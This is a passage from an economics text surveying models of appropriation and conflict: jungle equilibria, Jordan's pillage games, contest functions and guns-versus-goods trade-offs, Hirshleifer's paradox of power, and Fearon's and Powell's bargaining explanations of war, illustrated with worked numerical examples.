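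In *Pareto Efficiency in the Jungle*, Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2014) imagine a strong person and two weaker ones, one with a left shoe and the other with a right shoe. A single shoe is useless, so the strong person gains nothing from robbing either owner and leaves both alone. This is a jungle equilibrium, but it is inefficient because nobody has a usable pair.

Houba and colleagues solve this problem by letting the strong plan a series of robberies. The equilibria are then exactly the outcomes of choosing in order of strength, but some of these are still wasteful. Suppose there are two left shoes and one right shoe, Bob wants only pairs, and Ann has a use for single shoes. Bob may take all three, because the spare does him no harm, and Ann, who is weaker, can get it only if he gives it to her. In another example, the strong person does not care which of two goods he takes, the weak person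 would like a mixture, and only a trade is sure to lead to an efficient outcome. They conclude that the jungle sometimes needs gifts and even trade to be efficient.

These examples depend on people being exactly indifferent, which may be rare, but production creates a more general problem. Piccione notes that there may be several ways to make what the strongest person wants, and that this person has no reason to choose the one that leaves the most useful inputs for everyone else. If people also care about who lives where, there may be no equilibrium at all. Richter and Rubinstein place three houses in a circle and suppose that each of the two strongest people wants to live immediately clockwise of the other. Whichever of them doesn't can get there by forcing the weakest person to swap houses. The other then has a reason to do the same, so the swaps never end.

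### Strength that needs an excuse

In many organisations, even a powerful person must justify taking the best office. Rubinstein and Yıldız add this requirement to the housing jungle. Society accepts certain criteria, such as seniority or exam results. To keep an office, the occupant must rank first by at least one criterion in a group made up of the occupant and everyone who would prefer that office to the one they have. The occupant must also be stronger than anyone else in the group who ranks first by some criterion.

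The effect depends on which reasons people accept. If the only criterion is a single strict ranking, people choose in that order and strength makes no difference. If they accept any excuse, even "my name is Bob", the outcome is the same as in the ordinary jungle.

Between these extremes, the need for reasons can make outcomes worse. In one example the four people, from strongest to weakest, are in effect Bob, Ann, Carol and Dan. Bob likes office A best and B second, Ann likes B best and A second, and Carol and Dan both like A best. In the only equilibrium Ann has A and Bob has B, although both would gain by swapping. If Bob moved into A, he could not justify keeping it, because Dan is more senior and Carol has better exam results. Ann can justify it because she is the most senior. Other examples have no equilibrium. Rubinstein and Yıldız prove that, apart from some special cases, an efficient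 equilibrium exists for all preferences only if the ranking by strength fits the accepted criteria in a particular way.

### Power that depends on wealth

In the jungle, Bob remains stronger than Ann however little he owns. James Jordan's *Pillage and property* (2006) drops this assumption and also allows people to form groups. A group's power can depend on what its members own, and in the simplest version, power is the group's total wealth. Any group can rob a less powerful one with certainty and without losing anything. There is no limit to how much a person can consume.

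If the strong can take without cost, only two kinds of distribution are safe from robbery: one person has everything, or two people have half each. Jung (2008) gives a short proof in *Spatial Pillage Game*. If someone has some wealth but less than half, the others together have more than half and can rob that person. Someone who has more than half but not everything can rob the others.

More distributions are stable if people look ahead. Suppose that Bob has half of the wealth and Ann and Carol have a quarter each. If Carol stood aside, Bob could take Ann's quarter, and with three quarters he could then take Carol's too. Carol therefore has a reason to side with Ann, and together they are as powerful as Bob, which is enough to stop him. Jordan proved that the distributions that are stable in this sense are those in which everyone with any wealth has all of it, a half, a quarter, an eighth,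 and so on.

The strongest person will not necessarily take everything, even if force is free and wants are unlimited, because the others may see that they would be the next victims. But a distribution in which one person owns everything is also stable, and the model does not predict which of the stable distributions will arise.

The exact shares depend heavily on the formula for power. Rowat and Kerber find that if a group's power is the sum of the square roots of its members' wealth, the stable shares for three people who all own something are two thirds, a sixth and a sixth. Jordan proved that under another formula, no set of distributions is stable in the required sense. Kerber and colleagues combine the jungle with Jordan's model by adding a fixed strength to each person's wealth. They find that with three people, stable sets often do not exist and all three keep something only in special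 cases. If one person's fixed strength exceeds the others' combined fixed strength by more than the total wealth, that person can take everything, as in a jungle without limits.

Wealth that brings power can also prevent efficient outcomes. In Jordan's later *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009), landowners may block an efficient redistribution of land.

### Trade after force

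In the original jungle model, nobody trades. *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025) lets a stronger person use force first and then bargain with the weaker one. The stronger person can impose only some divisions of the goods by force, and property rights protect the rest.

In their example there are 4 units each of two goods, which we can again call bread and fish. Bob, the stronger, has a utility equal to his bread times his fish. Ann's is the square root of her bread plus the square root of her fish. Bob can impose any division in which four times his bread plus three times his fish is at most 16. If force alone decided the division, he would take 2 units of bread and 2⅔ of fish, for a utility of 5⅓. This is the jungle outcome, and it is inefficient because both could gain from a trade that left each of them with as much bread as fish.

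How Bob uses his force depends on who has more bargaining power. If Ann can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, Bob first imposes the jungle outcome. She then offers him just enough to match it, about 2.31 units of each good, and keeps about 1.69 of each.

If Bob makes the offer, he does better to start by taking 1 unit of bread and all 4 units of fish. His own utility is then only 4, but Ann has 3 units of bread and no fish, which is the worst he can do to her. She will then accept ¾ of a unit of each good, which leaves Bob with 3¼ of each. In intermediate cases, he moves further from the jungle outcome as his bargaining power grows. Houba and Luttens conclude that trade rarely begins from the jungle outcome.

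Bob's threat works only because he cannot use force again once bargaining starts. If he could, Ann would expect him to respond to a refusal by taking the bundle he likes best. This is the jungle outcome, and it would leave her with 2 units of bread and 1⅓ of fish. She could therefore insist on about 1.65 units of each good, more than twice as much as before.

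## What happens if taking costs effort?

In the jungle model, Bob always wins without spending anything on being strong, whereas robbers and armies spend a great deal and sometimes lose. Economists have therefore built models in which each side decides how much to spend on arming, and a contest function turns the two amounts into each side's chance of winning. These models explain strength, which the jungle model takes as given. But the modeller has to make more assumptions, including what weapons cost, how much a lead in weapons raises the chance of winning, and how much the winner can take.

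### Two contest functions

The most common contest function is the ratio form. If Ann arms at *a* and Bob at *b*, her chance of winning is

*a*/(*a* + *b*).

With twice as many weapons as Bob, she wins two contests in three. A more general version adds a decisiveness parameter, *m*, which sets how much a lead in weapons counts:

*a*ᵐ/(*a*ᵐ + *b*ᵐ).

If Ann has twice as many weapons as her opponent, her chance of winning is 59 per cent when *m* is ½ and 80 per cent when *m* is 2. As *m* grows without limit, the better-armed side becomes certain to win, as the stronger person is in the jungle model.

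The main rival is the difference form, which Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed because the existing literature had ignored it. Ann's chance of winning is then

1/(1 + e^(*k*(*b* − *a*))),

where e is about 2.718 and *k* measures decisiveness, as *m* does in the ratio form. Only the size of her lead matters. Ann does as well with 105 weapons against 100 as with 10 against 5, whereas under the ratio form her chance would be 51 per cent in one case and 67 per cent in the other.

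The two forms differ most when one side has no weapons. Under the ratio form, the unarmed side loses everything to an opponent with any weapons. Under the difference form it keeps something, which Hirshleifer finds reasonable because even an unopposed conqueror has to find the spoils and carry them off. He thinks the ratio form suits an open battlefield where everyone is well informed and weapons never lose their effect, while the difference form suits wars in which the losers have places to hide, information is poor and the victors get tired.

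Both forms have respectable theoretical foundations. The ratio form follows if luck multiplies the effect of each side's weapons in a particular way, and the difference form follows if luck adds to that effect in a particular way. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya group the derivations of contest functions into four kinds, all of which can produce the ratio form. Empirical evidence is scarcer, and in 2007 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate a contest function for armed conflict from data. Theorists prefer the ratio form partly because it is easier to work with. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that in several standard models the difference form leaves no equilibrium in which each side settles on a definite amount of arming.

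### Guns or goods

Suppose first that Ann and Bob compete for a prize worth 100 to each, and that *m* is 1. Ann's average payoff is 100*a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*. In the Nash equilibrium each spends 25 and has an even chance of winning, so the contest uses up half the value of the prize. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that in general each side spends *m*/4 of the prize, so more is wasted when weapons are more decisive.

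In a guns-and-goods model, the two sides also produce the prize. Ann and Bob each have 1 unit of labour. Ann can fish or make weapons, and Bob can grow corn or make weapons. Their fish and corn go into a joint output, which one can picture as a stew, of size

*f*^(14/15) × *c*^(1/15).

The exponents work as weights, so one per cent more fish raises output by about 14/15 of a per cent, while one per cent more corn raises it by only 1/15. If property is secure, neither side arms and output is 1. A competitive market then pays each side according to what its labour adds, so Ann gets 14/15 of the stew and Bob gets 1/15.

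Now suppose that nobody's property is secure and the winner of a contest takes the whole stew. Skaperdas and Vaidya set out this model for any output function in which doubling both ingredients doubles the output. Ann's average payoff is her chance of winning times the output:

*a*/(*a* + *b*) × (1 − *a*)^(14/15) × (1 − *b*)^(1/15).

A little more arming raises her chance of winning and reduces the output. At her best choice, the two effects are equal in percentage terms, which gives the first-order condition

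*b*/(*a*(*a* + *b*)) = (14/15)/(1 − *a*).

The left side is the percentage gain in her chance of winning from a small increase in arming, and the right side is the percentage loss of output. Bob's condition is the same except that corn has a weight of only 1/15:

*a*/(*b*(*a* + *b*)) = (1/15)/(1 − *b*).

The solution is *a* = 5/12 and *b* = 5/6, or about 0.42 and 0.83. Both sides of Ann's condition then equal 1.6, and both sides of Bob's equal 0.4. Ann has half as many weapons as Bob and wins a third of the time. She still fishes with 7/12 of her labour, but Bob farms with only 1/6 of his, and output falls to about 0.54.

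| | Secure property | Insecure property |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's arming | 0 | 0.42 |
| Bob's arming | 0 | 0.83 |
| Output | 1 | 0.54 |
| Ann's average income | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Bob's average income | 0.07 | 0.36 |

In this model, Bob ends up with twice Ann's income although her labour contributes nearly all the output. This is the reverse of what economists usually expect, which is that a person who produces more earns more.

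### Why the better producer is weaker

Suppose that Ann and Bob each start with half their labour in weapons. If either moves another hundredth of a unit into weapons, their own chance of winning rises by about 1 per cent. Output falls by 1.9 per cent if Ann does this, but by only 0.13 per cent if Bob does, so Ann would do better to arm less and Bob would do better to arm more. Ann is weaker in equilibrium because taking her labour out of the boat reduces output more.

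The result passes the steps test. No assumption favours Bob in a fight, and his advantage appears only after one works out what each side gives up to get weapons and then finds the Nash equilibrium.

The result also holds under some other assumptions. Suppose that fish and corn simply add up, and that Ann's labour produces four times as much as Bob's. Ann and Bob again arm at exactly 5/12 and 5/6, and Ann again wins a third of the time. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that the result holds for a general class of contest functions that treat both sides alike. With the difference form, Ann is also less likely to win than Bob whenever either of them arms.

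However, the model also assumes that Ann and Bob are equally good at making weapons, and this assumption matters more. In the version where outputs add up, if Ann is twice as good as Bob at producing both goods and weapons, Bob puts twice as much labour as Ann into weapons (0.75 units against 0.375), and each wins half the time. If Ann's advantage in weapons were greater than her advantage in goods, she would be the stronger side. In the model, then, each side leans towards the activity it is relatively better at, which is its comparative advantage. Equal skill with weapons is a natural assumption for a fisherman and a farmer, but a poor one for an industrial country facing an agricultural country, because factories that make good tractors can usually make good tanks.

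Ann's poverty also depends on the rule that the winner takes everything. Suppose half the stew is secure, so that the market divides it 14 to 1 in Ann's favour, and only the other half is at stake. Ann now arms at about 0.11 and Bob at about 0.66. She is even weaker than before and wins only 14 per cent of the time, but she gets 54 per cent of the output overall. So when output is partly secure, the more productive person is still militarily weaker but may not be poorer.

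Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that knights, lords and other specialists in violence generally lived better than the peasants they ruled. This gives the models some historical support, but not much, since everyone who built one already knew it. They also describe a more surprising idea from a 2005 model by Francisco Gonzalez, in which people may refuse a better technology even if it is free, because being more productive would weaken them in the contest. Skaperdas and Vaidya suggest this as a reason why the water mill, which the Romans had by the first century AD, did not come into general use until the eleventh.

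The basic model does not produce this refusal by itself. In the version where outputs add up, becoming four times as productive as Bob cuts Ann's share from a half to a third, but the stew grows and her income rises from 0.5 to 0.83, so she would build the mill. Gonzalez's conclusion depends on further assumptions about what happens over time, and the slow spread of one machine could have many other causes.

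### The poorer side fights harder

Conflict can also remove the advantage of starting with more wealth. Suppose that Ann and Bob are equally productive, but Ann has 1.4 units of labour and Bob has 0.6. The winner takes their combined output, and *m* is 1. Each then puts 0.5 units of labour into weapons, which is 36 per cent of Ann's labour and 83 per cent of Bob's. They have equal chances of winning an output of 1, so each gets 0.5 on average, although Ann started with more than twice as much labour.

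*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer 1991) gave this tendency its name. Poorer or smaller contestants in a struggle for power often improve their position relative to richer ones, although one might expect the strong to grow stronger. They do so because they rationally put a larger share of their resources into fighting. An hour spent on weapons reduces output by the same amount whether Bob or Ann spends it, and would bring either of them the same gain, since both are fighting over the same stew. Bob has fewer hours, so the same number of hours is a larger share of his time. Hirshleifer uses the paradox to explain why politics often redistributes income from the rich to the poor, and he and two colleagues later tested it in the laboratory.

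The contest improves Bob's position relative to Ann's but leaves him with less than the 0.6 he would have had with secure property. He loses a sixth of his income, while Ann loses nearly two thirds of hers. He gains only if he starts out poorer still. With 0.4 units of labour against Ann's 1.6, he makes only weapons and ends up with about 0.49, while Ann gets about 0.61.

The paradox also has a limit in this model. When Ann has 1.4 and Bob has 0.6, the two stay level as *m* rises from 1 to 1.5, with each arming more heavily. At 1.5 Bob has put all his labour into weapons, so above that he cannot match Ann's arming and she pulls ahead. This agrees with Hirshleifer's finding that the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough.

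Garfinkel and Skaperdas trace the perfect equality between unequal rivals to two assumptions, that both sides care only about their average payoff and that their contributions to output simply add up. If either side dislikes risk, or if each side's labour is more useful when the other side also works, the richer side arms more and is more likely to win. Changing to the difference form still leaves the two sides equally armed until the poorer one runs out of labour.

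High decisiveness can also cause anarchy to break down. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) defines anarchy as a system in which contestants seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Hirshleifer regards it as a kind of order, because each side finds a balance between producing and fighting. It lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and everyone earns enough to survive. Otherwise it gives way to formless disorder or to a more organised system such as a hierarchy. The jungle is highly decisive, since its ranking is fixed and the stronger side always wins, so Hirshleifer would expect anarchy there to have already collapsed.

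### Peace without property rights

In every example so far that used the ratio form, both sides armed whenever property was insecure. The ratio form makes this unavoidable, because if neither side has weapons, each has an even chance of winning, and whoever makes the first knife raises that chance from 50 to 100 per cent with almost no effort. The form therefore rules out peace, which Hirshleifer considered a crucial flaw. It also rules out submission by one side, because an armed side facing an unarmed one needs hardly any weapons, and the unarmed side could then gain by arming a little.

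The conclusion that both sides will arm is built into the ratio form, which assumes that the smallest weapon beats none. It can disappear under the difference form. In Hirshleifer's example of the difference form, the prize is 100 and *k* is 0.04. The first unit a side spends on arming raises its chance of winning by at most one percentage point, which is worth 1, the same as the unit spent. Neither side gains by arming, so each gets 50. Under the ratio form with an *m* of 1, each would get 25.

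In a second example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side spends about 66. The second spends nothing and keeps a 6.7 per cent chance of success, which leaves it better off than spending heavily to catch up. Ewerhart and Sun extend this to any number of contestants in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*. They find that at most one contestant arms if luck plays a large or moderate part, and that some choose their level of arming at random if it plays a small part.

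The same thing happens when Ann and Bob fight over their stew under the difference form. If *k* is 0.1, neither arms, output is 1 and each gets half. If *k* is 1, Bob puts about 0.79 of his labour into weapons and Ann puts in none. She keeps 31 per cent of an output of 0.90. She could raise her share by arming, but the fish she would lose are worth more than the stew she would gain. Both earn much more than they did under the ratio form, because Ann fishes all day.

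Skaperdas reached similar conclusions in his 1992 article *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights*. He showed that two sides can avoid conflict without property rights, even if they deal with each other only once, and that they can cooperate even when one dominates the other. Unlike the two farmers, who left each other's barns alone for fear of retaliation in later seasons, Ann and Bob have only one season. They hold back because the first few weapons would bring in less than they cost.

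"Cooperation" is too favorable a word for what Ann does when *k* is 1. She contributes nearly all the output, and the armed side takes more than two thirds without resistance. An observer who saw only the lack of fighting might wrongly think that property was secure.

### Swords and walls

In the models so far, the same weapons serve for attack and defence. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares*, separate offensive weapons from fortifications, which can protect goods but not take them. They find that their model can have an equilibrium in which nobody makes offensive weapons and property is completely secure.

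For example, suppose Ann has 1 unit of labour. She first builds walls, then uses the rest of her labour to produce goods. Bob sees the walls and decides how many weapons to make, with each unit using up 1 unit of his own goods. Suppose also that one unit of walls cancels four units of weapons, so that if Ann builds *w* units of walls and Bob makes *b* units of weapons, he takes the share *b*/(*b* + 4*w*) of her goods. If *w* is 0.2, Ann has 0.8 units of goods. Bob's first small amount of weapons would gain him only as many goods as it used up, and any more would gain him less than that. He therefore makes none, and Ann keeps all 0.8 units.

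If a unit of walls cancels only a quarter of a unit of weapons, Ann would have to put 0.8 of her labour into walls to deter Bob, leaving her with 0.2 in goods. She does better, keeping 0.25, if she puts half her labour into walls and lets him take half the goods she makes. In this example, deterrence is worthwhile if a unit of walls cancels at least one unit of weapons.

Peace is possible here even with a version of the ratio form, because Bob would be attacking someone who already has defences. For this to work, Bob must see the walls before he arms, and Ann must be unable to take them down afterwards. If they chose at the same time, Ann would have no reason to build walls against an unarmed neighbour, and without walls Bob would arm. Stone walls meet these conditions better than soldiers, because Ann could quietly send soldiers home.

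Ann is a fifth poorer than she would be in a textbook exchange economy, although the outcome looks just like one. Nobody steals or carries a weapon, and each side owns what it has made, so her loss would not appear in crime figures.

In *Predation and Accumulation*, Grossman and Kim (1995) model two families over many generations. While the predator family is much poorer than the prey family, the prey family tolerates some theft, because deterring it would take more resources than it would save. Over the generations, the prey family's property becomes less secure and the predator family grows relatively richer. Eventually the prey family builds enough defences to stop the attacks, but it then accumulates productive capital more slowly than the earlier generations that were robbed. A country with no theft therefore doesn't necessarily grow faster than one with a little.

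### Opening a border

In the oil and butter model, the earlier example of the theorem of the second best, a country can lose by opening to trade. A numerical example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a country has 100 units of land, each of which yields a barrel of oil, and 100 units of labour, each of which makes either a tub of butter or a gun. Everyone's utility is the square root of the product of their oil and butter. Two groups each own half the labour and a quarter of the land. The other half of the land belongs to whoever can hold it, and the groups divide it according to the ratio form.

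Each group spends a quarter of the value of the contested oil on guns, just as Ann and Bob each spent a quarter of the fixed prize. Without foreign trade, the price of a barrel is 0.8 tubs of butter. The contested oil is then worth 40 tubs, so the two groups together spend 20 units of labour on guns. The country consumes 100 barrels and 80 tubs.

Now the border opens to trade at a world price of 4/3 tubs of butter per barrel of oil. The contested oil is worth more, so spending on guns rises to 33.3. The country makes 66.7 tubs of butter and exports 25 barrels of oil for another 33.3 tubs, so it consumes 75 barrels and 100 tubs. Its total utility falls about 3 per cent, from 89.4 to 86.6. A country with the same land and labour but secure property would have gained about 1 per cent at that price.

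The failure test is easy to apply because the model gives exact limits. Opening the border does harm if the world price is between 0.8 and about 2.2. If all the land is secure, it does no harm at any world price. If all the land is contested, it does harm at prices between about 0.67 and 6.

Insecurity can change what a country exports. With secure land, oil would cost 1 tub of butter at home, so at a world price of 0.9 the country would import it. The armed groups take workers away from making butter, which makes butter scarce and lowers the home price of oil to 0.8, so the country exports oil instead. Skaperdas and Vaidya call this a distortion of comparative advantage.

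These results would have been hard to guess, but they depend on guns taking workers away from butter and not from oil. Ernesto Dal Bó and Pedro Dal Bó examined this in 2011 with a model in which appropriation uses a lot of labour. A boom in an industry that employs few people increases fighting, since there is more to seize and wages are no more attractive. A slump in an industry that employs many people also increases it, because the workers have less to lose. They find that taxing capital to subsidise wages can make everyone better off, including the owners of the capital, if it draws enough people out of robbery, although standard theory would treat the subsidy as a waste.

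Other models reach a range of conclusions about trade with a possible enemy. *Competing for Claims to Property* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1995) shows that insecure property can make one or both sides want to commit in advance not to trade. According to Skaperdas and Vaidya, a 2022 model has a large country cut off trade with a smaller future adversary, which would otherwise gain more from the exchange and arm more heavily. But in a 2020 model, two enemies with similar resources arm less if they trade directly than if both trade only with a third country. So when property is insecure, trade is not always beneficial, but there is no general case against it either.

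The oil and butter model does better on the prediction test than the stew. It is based on a version that Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Constantinos Syropoulos published in 2008. Five years later Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas published a study of Colombia, where oil prices rose by 137 per cent between 1998 and 2005. They found that the rise increased paramilitary attacks by an additional 14 per cent in the average oil-producing municipality, and that higher prices for coal and gold had similar effects. Another study attributes 14 to 24 per cent of the average violence in African countries between 1997 and 2010 to rising mineral prices. This is good evidence that people fight more over land when its output becomes more valuable, which is the step the model's result mostly depends on. It is weaker evidence for the conclusion about trade, since neither figure shows whether the extra fighting cost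 a country more than it earned from the higher prices.

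## Why would two sides fight if they could settle?

When Ann and Bob armed to contest their stew, their average incomes were the same whether they fought for all of it or divided it in proportion to their chances of winning, because fighting destroyed nothing beyond the resources they had put into weapons. Real fighting also burns crops, wrecks ports and kills people, so two armed sides who know the odds should both prefer to divide the prize. Wars happen anyway. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon regards this as the central puzzle about war.

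### The bargaining range

Suppose Ann and Bob dispute a territory worth 100. If they go to war, Ann has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 10. On average, war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to Ann and 40 − 10 = 30 to Bob. Ann prefers peace if she gets more than 50, and Bob prefers it if he gets more than 30, which leaves less than 70 for Ann. Any split that gives Ann between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both of them than war.

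Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If *p* is Ann's chance of winning and *c*ᴀ and *c*ʙ are the two sides' costs as shares of the prize, the range runs from *p* − *c*ᴀ to *p* + *c*ʙ. Its width is the combined cost of the war, here 20, because the two sides save that much by not fighting.

If Ann holds only 30 of the territory today, attacking would gain her 20 on average. Bob would end up with 30 on average if she attacked, so he does better to give her a little over 20 and keep almost 50. The border moves because Ann could attack, but she has no reason to do so once Bob has made the concession. Many theorists nonetheless took a gain of this kind as enough to explain a war.

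The same is true of the robbery model. With a 90 per cent chance of success, Bob gained 6.5 loaves on average from robbing Ann, while she lost 9. If Ann could pay him to stay away, any payment between 6.5 and 9 loaves would leave both better off than a robbery. The payment would be peaceful but still appropriation, since Bob would get the bread by threatening to take it.

Fearon's result requires one true probability of winning, sides that don't enjoy gambling with their territory, and a prize that can be split at any point. If the sides dislike risk, the range of splits they both prefer to war is wider. He finds none of these assumptions very demanding, so he looks for the causes of war in whatever prevents the two sides from finding a split in that range or keeping to it.

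### What each side hides

The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about the odds. Suppose Ann still thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of winning, but Bob thinks his own chance is 65 per cent. Ann will not accept less than 50 and Bob will not accept less than 55, so they need 105 in total and the prize is only 100. They can't both be right about the odds, and if they shared what they knew about their armies, they would find a split that both preferred to war. But a side that looks stronger gets a better deal, so each has a reason to exaggerate its strength and to distrust what the other says.

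Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. The Japanese government was willing to compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not reveal its war plans without making them less likely to work.

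Two sides can also agree about the odds and still fight, if one doesn't know how much a war would cost the other. Suppose Ann thinks a war is equally likely to cost Bob 10 or 35. She makes one demand, and he fights only if war would be better for him than giving in. If she demands 70, he gives in either way. If she demands 95, he gives in if his cost is 35 and fights if it is 10, so she is equally likely to get 95 or a war worth 50 to her. That averages 72.5, which is more than 70, so she demands 95. Asking Bob about his costs would not help, because he would say 10 in either case.

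In July 1914, the German secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. A government can make its threats more believable by mobilising troops, which a bluffer would hesitate to do, but mobilising also makes war more likely.

Hidden information explains the start of a war better than its length. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the two sides usually know each other's strength well. He also points out that Britain became more willing to fight during 1939 because it grew more certain about Hitler's aims. If ignorance alone had kept Britain and Germany from a deal, learning more should have brought them closer to one.

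### Promises that power undoes

Even two sides that know everything about each other may fight if one of them is about to become much stronger. Suppose the territory yields 100 a year forever. The winner of a war keeps it for good, but the damage permanently reduces the yield to 80. Both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, so an income of 1 a year forever, starting now, is worth 10 today. Ann has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year, and from next year her chance will be 70 per cent.

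If Bob attacks now, his average payoff is 0.7 × 80 × 10 = 560. If he waits, the most Ann can give him this year is the whole 100. From next year she could get an average of 0.7 × 80 = 56 a year by fighting, so she will not settle for less, and Bob can expect at most 44 a year. Those later payments are worth 0.9 × 44 × 10 = 396 in today's terms, so Bob attacks because waiting would get him at most 496.

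Both would have been better off with a permanent split of 30 a year for Ann and 70 for Bob. That split is worth 300 to Ann and 700 to Bob today, while war brings them 240 and 560. But Bob could not trust Ann to accept 30 a year once she was able to get 56, and nobody can force her to keep her word. Fearon and Powell call this a commitment problem. Bob attacks to avoid the peace terms he would later have to accept, even if he does not fear that Ann will attack him.

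The size and speed of the change both matter. With these numbers, Bob attacks only if Ann's chance of winning jumps by more than about 31 percentage points. If it rises by 10 points a year for four years, they can avoid war. Ann can let Bob have the whole yield for those four years and then take 56 a year. This arrangement is worth about 633 to Bob today, and neither side could do better by fighting in any year. Ann might also avoid war by giving up some of the sources of her new strength, as European states sometimes did when they allowed their rivals compensating gains in territory.

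An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose that, in the original example, attacking first raises either side's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. Ann then needs at least 65 to hold back and Bob needs at least 45, a total of 110. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a side that waits gives the advantage to its rival. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage alone causes many wars, since the European powers of 1914 had already lived in peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more often narrows the bargaining range, which makes the other obstacles harder to overcome.

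### Prizes that nobody can divide

Some prizes seem impossible to split, such as the Spanish throne, and a dispute over which prince should have it led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war, but he notes that states can pay each other or link one dispute to another. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out building contracts. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, adds that rulers in earlier times may often have had too little gold to buy off a rival.

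Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If Ann and Bob cannot divide the territory, they can draw lots for it, with a 60 per cent chance for Ann. The draw is worth 60 to her and 40 to him, while war, which is also a kind of lottery, is worth only 50 and 30. The commitment problem is that whoever loses the draw may refuse to hand over the territory.

### Guns at the negotiating table

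So far, the odds of winning have been fixed, but in the models of arming the two sides set them by buying weapons. They may arm even if they expect to settle, because weapons improve a side's bargaining position. *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming* (Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas, 2012) models this, and Skaperdas and Vaidya use the model to explain why some societies spend so much more than others on security.

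Two sides have a combined income of *Y*. Courts, police or treaties protect a share σ of it, and the rest is open to dispute. Each side first chooses how much to arm and then whether to settle or fight. Either can start a fight alone. In a fight, only a share φ of the contested income survives, and the winner takes it, with odds given by the ratio form of the contest function. In a settlement, a norm β decides how much weapons count. Ann's share of the contested income is

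β × (her share of all the weapons) + (1 − β) × ½.

The two sides divide the contested income in proportion to their weapons if β is 1, and equally if β is 0. Standard theories of bargaining, in which each side's threat is to fight, imply that β equals φ.

Suppose *Y* is 100, σ is 0.2 and φ is 0.5. Each side has 10 that nobody can take, and 80 is in dispute. If they expect to fight, each spends φ(1 − σ)*Y*/4 = 10 on weapons. Each has an even chance of winning the 40 that survives the fighting, so its average income is 10 + 20 − 10 = 20. If they expect to settle, each spends β(1 − σ)*Y*/4 = 20β on weapons, and its income is 10 + 40 − 20β = 50 − 20β.

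| Outcome | Weapons, each side | Income, each side | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Settle, weapons count fully (β = 1) | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Settle, standard bargaining (β = 0.5) | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Settle, weapons ignored (β = 0) | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Military spending is therefore a poor guide to how peaceful a place is. Two sides that settle entirely according to their weapons spend twice as much on them as two sides that fight, because they are competing for 80 rather than the 40 that would survive a fight. Garfinkel and colleagues give the example of France and Germany, whose forces repeatedly confronted each other across their border for four decades before the First World War and whose citizens now cross it without checks. They credit this change to treaties and institutions, which raise σ, and to norms, which lower β.

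### When a settlement cannot hold

Fighting is always an equilibrium in this model, because if Ann is sure Bob will fight, she gains nothing by offering to settle. Settlement is also an equilibrium, but only if neither side could gain by secretly arming for a fight while the other prepares to settle.

The temptation to fight is greatest when weapons do not affect the terms of a settlement, because then neither side has any. Under the ratio form, one knife is enough to defeat an unarmed opponent. If Bob brings one, he gets his secure 10 plus the 40 that survives the fight, minus the cost of the knife, which is slightly less than the 50 he would get from settling. If 80 per cent of the contested income survived, he would get almost 74, and an unarmed settlement would collapse.

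In general, when φ is more than ½, settlement is possible only if

β ≥ 1 − 2√(φ(1 − φ)).

If φ is 0.8, β must be at least 0.2. At 0.2, each side spends 4 on weapons and has an income of 46. If Bob secretly arms for a fight against an opponent with 4 units of weapons, his best choice is to spend 12, which also leaves him with 46 on average. The few weapons each side holds therefore make a surprise attack pointless, as Ann's walls do in the model of swords and fortifications.

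The secure share σ does not affect whether a settlement holds, only how much the two sides lose if it fails. The number of parties does affect whether it holds. With three, an equal share is only a third, so bringing one knife is profitable if more than about a third of the contested income survives. The model takes the norm as given, but Skaperdas and Vaidya suggest that low values of β are more likely in small societies, whose members can punish one another over time for breaking a norm.

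### Is peace built in?

The bargaining range does not do very well on the steps test, because it follows quickly from the assumption that war is costly. But it passes the replacement test. It survives changes in the odds, in the division of costs and in attitudes to risk, and Powell's lottery preserves it even when nobody can divide the prize. The prediction that the two sides will settle is much less robust, because it also requires shared information and enforceable promises, and replacing either with an equally plausible assumption can lead to war. A model that assumes costly war, full information and binding agreements comes close to building in peace.

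These models do best on the failure test. In the examples, peace fails if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120 per cent, if power shifts by more than 31 points at once, or if more than half the contested income survives a fight and the norm doesn't depend on weapons. Whether Ann and Bob fight depends on how destructive fighting is, what each knows and which promises they can enforce. People can at least partly observe all three. The jungle model and the simplest robbery model omit them.

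If leaders often had private information about military strength, a rival's tough stance in a crisis should make them less confident of victory. Fearon knew of no clear case in which this happened, although leaders very often revised their views of a rival's willingness to fight. This counts against the version of the private-information explanation that relies on military strength. The settlement model is hard to test because nobody has a direct measure of β. An economist who is free to choose β after seeing a country's military budget can explain a wide range of budgets.

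Powell also worries that "commitment problem" could become a label for any war that hidden information does not explain. He tries to prevent this by deriving several kinds of war from one condition, that the shift in power is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting.

### If one side can remove the other

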